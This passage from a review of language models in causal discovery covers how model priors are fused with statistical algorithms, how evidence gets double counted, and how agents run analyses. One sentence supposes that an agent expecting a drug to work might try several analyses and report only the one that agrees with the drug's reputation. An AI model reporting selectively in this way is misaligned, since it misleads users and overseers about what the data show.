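| Alarm | 46 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 118.7 | 76.8 |

The researchers take the model's larger errors from names alone as evidence that it hadn't memorised the graphs. The errors also show how far the model was from replacing an algorithm. On Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network, even the better graph needed more corrections than an empty graph.

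A fairer comparison would give the algorithm the model's background knowledge, such as the time order of the variables, or give the model the algorithm's data with the variable names anonymised. If the algorithm has only observations, the scoring should also accept any graph in the correct equivalence class. Susanti and Färber instead compared one model's answers with and without data, which measures what the data add.

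### Keeping the model out of the decision

Researchers disagree about what role a model should have. Some would let it help with the work but not decide any causal relation, others combine its judgments with the results of algorithms, and others let it run the analysis.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model should not determine whether a causal link exists or which way it points, either directly or by giving an algorithm a prior.

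Their theoretical argument is that a language model predicts each word from the words before it, whereas a causal graph predicts each variable from its direct causes. This shows that the two have different structures, but not that a model can't state true causal relations. Any probability distribution over text can be written as a series of next-word predictions, including the distribution of text written by someone who understands causes perfectly.

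The argument from experiments is stronger, at least for models that read numbers directly. When Wu and colleagues added data to prompts about 14 published networks, GPT-3.5 failed to produce a usable result on 11. A GPT-4 model's F1 score rose on five networks and fell on nine, and its average dropped from 0.52 to 0.50. These models are old, and a current model could run a statistical program instead of reading the numbers directly.

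Wu and colleagues also object to adding a model's beliefs to the score of a causal graph. In the usual method, the total score is one term for how well the graph fits the data plus another for how well it fits the model's beliefs. They say this addition lacks mathematical correctness, but Bayes' rule prescribes exactly that when both terms are logarithms of probabilities:

log P(graph given data) = log P(data given graph) + log P(graph) + a constant

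The objection holds if the second term is an arbitrary number of points instead of a log probability, because then nothing determines how many rows of data should outweigh the model's answer.

Their most useful experiment tested whether the data correct a model's errors in such a system. They gave GPT-4 either carefully edited background information or general text from sources such as Wikipedia. The edited text led to fewer wrong beliefs, but the combined score ruled out only a small share of the wrong beliefs with either kind of text. Markov equivalence probably explains part of this, since the data can't correct a reversed arrow if both directions fit equally well.

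Wu and colleagues would use a language model only to guide the search for a causal graph. They take the model's suggestions on where to start, which links to change and how to break loops, but use a statistical score to choose the final graph. In tests on ten networks, starting from a model's suggestions worked better than standard methods for medium and large graphs but not for small ones.

Even this role gives the model some influence over the decision. It first removes pairs of variables that seem very unlikely to be causally related, and the search never scores a link between them unless a later step restores the pair. When two equivalent graphs have the same score, the direction of a link in the final graph can also depend on where the search started.

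Zheng and colleagues define the model's role more clearly. In their system, an agent can explain methods, flag missing data and run the algorithm that the user selects, but its suggestions affect the graph only if the user explicitly adopts them as assumptions. The user must also approve small choices, such as dropping a column or changing a threshold, because these can alter the result. This approval leaves a record of which arrows are based on data and which on someone's belief, but it doesn't make the suggestions more accurate if the user accepts all of them.

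### Merging a model's graph with an algorithm's

The simplest way to combine language models' judgments with statistical results is to average their probabilities. Kitson and Constantinou call their version probabilistic fusion. Language models give a probability for each link and a confidence level for its direction. Three statistical algorithms analyse many samples of data, and the share of runs that produce each result is used as that result's probability.

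| | A → B | B → A | Direction unknown | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Algorithms | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.20 | 0.075 |

The average probability that a link exists is 0.925, and A → B is the more likely direction. The program adds each link with a probability of at least 0.3, starting with the most probable, unless its arrow would create a loop.

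Across the 26 networks, the merged graphs had a mean F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the algorithms and 0.57 for the models. The merged graphs scored higher than the better of the two sources on 22 networks, and their average gain over it across all 26 was 0.056. Most of the improvement came from getting the direction of links right. The algorithms had the wrong direction, or only weak evidence for a direction, on 312 true links, and merging corrected 210 of them.

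The method always gives the models and the algorithms equal weight, so no step checks the models against the data. Kitson and Constantinou didn't test meaningless names, but the effect can be worked out from the formula. If the models reported no links at all, the formula would halve each of the algorithms' probabilities and drop any link below 0.6, because it would then fall under the threshold. If the models reported a nonexistent link with a probability of 0.6 or more, it would enter the graph without support from any algorithm, unless it created a loop. Choosing the best weights for each network would have raised F1 by another 0.027, but that requires knowing the true graph.

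*CauScientist* describes a system that makes the model's suggestions pass a statistical test.

1. An algorithm draws one graph from the data and the model draws another from the names. The system starts with whichever has the better score.
2. The model proposes adding, removing or reversing one arrow. A program rejects impossible changes, such as those that create a loop.
3. The program rescores the graph and accepts the change only if the score improves. It lists rejected changes in the next prompt so that the model doesn't repeat them.

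The score is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. If a yes/no variable has two yes/no causes, adding a third raises the number of parameters from 4 to 8. With 5,000 rows, the logarithm of the data's probability must then rise by more than 17 to justify the new arrow, even if the variables' names make the link plausible.

The data in these tests were unusually informative because they included simulated experiments that set each variable in turn. Such experiments can reveal causal directions that observations don't determine. With observations alone, a backwards arrow could get the same score as the correct one, and the program would then reject the reversal because it wouldn't improve the score.

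The table gives results with FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden causes.

| F1 score | Qwen3-32B, names only | FCI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Asia | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Child | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Alarm | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The combination always improved on FCI but did worse than the model alone on three of the four networks. On the cancer network, the model's own graph was perfect, so unless the model produced a worse one inside the system, a wrong graph must have scored better than the right one. A statistical check can therefore remove correct knowledge as well as errors.

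Results were better with AVICI, a neural network trained to infer causal graphs from data. The combined system was perfect on the cancer network and scored 0.97 on Asia. On Alarm, the largest network, it needed 17.8 corrections, compared with 61.8 for the language model alone. But AVICI alone needed only 19.4, so most of that improvement came from AVICI.

The paper includes no test with meaningless names, but the system would still have the algorithm's graph to start from.

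In *PRCD-MAP*, Shan and Zhou (2026) use the data to determine how much to trust each of the model's suggestions. Their method is for time series, such as hourly measurements of air pollution. The model supplies a probability for each possible link, and the program adjusts it by raising its odds to a power called the trust. For example, a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. A trust of ½ changes them to 3 to 1, and a trust of 0 makes them even.

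| Trust | Adjusted probability | Relative penalty for including the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| ½ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The program then looks for links that fit the data well enough to justify their penalties. A link that the model rated as likely needs less evidence from the data to stay. After each round, the program compares the links it found with the model's suggestions and raises its trust in the model where they agree. It also takes neighbouring links into account, so trust in the model can be higher in one part of the graph than in another.

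Shan and Zhou measured success as the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. PCMCI+ in the table is a version of PC for time series.

| | Air quality | Medical | Traffic, anonymised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI+ | 0.570 | 0.540 | 0.615 |
| PRCD-MAP without a prior | 0.626 | 0.494 | 0.611 |
| PRCD-MAP with language models' priors | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.613 |

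For the traffic data, the models were given only anonymous indices, so they had no useful knowledge to draw on. Trust fell to its minimum, and the result was almost the same as without a prior. This is the clearest evidence from the three systems of what happens when names are uninformative.

The content of the models' suggestions seems to have mattered less than how the program used them. Shan and Zhou attribute to that content 0.025 of the 0.067 gain on the air quality data and 0.021 of the 0.089 gain on the medical data. They attribute the rest to the framework for using priors and to the adjustment of trust. The division is rough because they estimated part of it on artificial data.

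The trust calculation is also limited because it can only detect when a suggestion conflicts with the links found in the data. If the data fit both causal directions equally well, it cannot detect that a suggested direction is wrong.

*CauTion* (2026) first takes a vote among several algorithms, which settles up to 96% of the links, and uses the language model only where the algorithms' evidence is unreliable. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* turns a model's judgments into constraints and combines them with independence tests. This raised average F1 from 0.64 to 0.71, while a model given only the variable names scored 0.48.

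Batool and colleagues keep the links on which a model and an algorithm agree, and score the disputed ones by their fit to the data and the model's consistency. Their system had the highest F1 on four of five networks, but GES alone did better on the fifth, about walking (0.79 against 0.68). Without descriptions of the variables, F1 on the Alzheimer's network fell from 0.88 to 0.65, still well above the 0.34 from data alone.

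### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining a model's answer with data works properly only if the two are separate evidence. If the model has already seen the data, its answer partly summarizes them, and combining the two counts the data twice.

*LLM-Prior* (2025) gives an example of the correct calculation. A user says they believe a coin is fair, and the model turns that belief into a prior worth 5 imaginary heads and 5 imaginary tails. The coin then lands heads 8 times in 10. Adding the real flips to the imaginary ones gives 13 heads and 7 tails, so the estimated chance of heads is 65%.

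Now suppose the model was given the ten flips before it answered. Its answer might be equivalent to 13 heads and 7 tails, which already combines the prior and the data. An analyst who mistakes this for a prior and adds the ten flips again gets 21 heads and 9 tails, or 70% heads. This estimate is too close to the data, and it looks too certain because it seems to rest on 30 flips instead of 20.

Data about causes can be counted twice in the same way. If a model's prior knowledge gives a causal relation odds of 4 to 1 and the data favour it by a factor of 3, the correct odds are 12 to 1. If the model reports 12 to 1 and the analyst multiplies by 3 again, the analyst gets 36 to 1. Prior knowledge can also be counted twice, for instance when an analyst treats a model's agreement as independent confirmation although both learned from the same textbook.

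Keeping the data out of the prompt avoids the first problem only if the model wasn't exposed to the data in training. A model trained on a published analysis of a dataset may give an answer that already reflects that analysis, even if the prompt contains only names.

Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't produce independent evidence. If a model gives a link a probability of 0.9 three times, the average is still 0.9. Treating the answers as independent, starting from even odds, would give odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* found that pooling repeated answers as if they were independent made the prior overconfident. The averaging that Kitson and Constantinou use avoids this error.

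Language models face the same difficulty when they combine reports themselves. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested them on reports that were each right 65% of the time, some of which shared a source. If both answers are equally likely to begin with, three independent reports that agree are right about 86% of the time, while three that repeat one source are still right only 65% of the time. Telling a model to count each source once is a common remedy, but Shao and colleagues found that its value depended on how the model answered without the instruction. Following the rule more closely did not always mean giving better answers.

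### Letting an agent run the analysis

An agent that runs statistical software can take its estimate from the data, even if it used variable names to plan the analysis. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) tested how much the software matters by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a fixed plan for estimating a treatment's effect and varying its other resources. In one version, the model had a few rows of data and the location of the data file. In others, it had the whole dataset in the prompt, the ability to run code, or that ability plus instructions to use a particular statistical method. The last version, a complete workflow of prepared steps, gave the most accurate estimates and the most reliable margins of error.

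Because the plan was fixed, this is good evidence that an agent can carry out an estimate, but not that it can decide how to make one. The researchers also used a famous dataset on job training, for which the published effect on earnings is $1,794. Since the result is well known, they had to rule out that the agent was reciting it from memory.

Newer benchmarks try to separate research design from calculation. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) asks a model for both a design and an estimate and scores them separately, because correct code can carry out a bad design. *CausalVerify* (2026) makes the model commit to a design before seeing any data and stores a digital fingerprint of it so that any later change can be detected. One version of the test replaces the model's design with a correct one, which helps show whether an error came from the design or the calculation.

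Committing to a design first is also useful outside benchmarks. Otherwise, an agent that expects a drug to work could try several analyses and report the one that agrees with the drug's reputation. The drug's name would then influence which results the user saw, even though all the results came from the data.

### Which steps a model can do

A causal study begins with choosing variables, and a model can reasonably suggest some. A researcher can't learn from a table which important column is missing, but a model with medical knowledge may suggest recording how ill patients were before treatment. Direct evidence that models help with this step is limited. Batool and colleagues used the variables that their system identified as causes of lung cancer to predict which patients had it. These predictions ranked patients better than those from competing methods (0.78 against at most 0.65, where guessing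 scores 0.5). But good predictors need not be causes. Receiving treatment for lung cancer, for example, would also predict who has the disease.

A model can also draft the causal graph, especially on a familiar subject. The directions it gives the arrows are the most useful part of the draft, and its judgments about which links are direct need more checking. The graph should note whether each arrow came from the model, an expert or the data, so that nobody later mistakes the model's suggestions for findings.

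Testing the graph requires data. A model can work out what the graph predicts, for example that rain and braking distance are independent once we know whether the road is wet, and it can check that prediction against the data. If the graph fails the test, it needs revision. If it passes, equivalent graphs pass too, and only an experiment or further assumptions can distinguish them. A second model's approval does not test the graph, because both models may have learned the same mistake from the same text.

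An agent can write and run the code to estimate an effect once someone has established that the data can answer the question. A person should check this, because the agents that Leban and colleagues tested often got it wrong. A prior based on names can help when data are scarce. With 20 rows from a dataset released after the model's training, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* found errors 5.7% lower with meaningful descriptions than with anonymised ones. However, the model's knowledge covered which effects were positive, negative or zero, but not how large they were. In the two-hospital example, even the sign of the effect has to come from data on each hospital's own patients.
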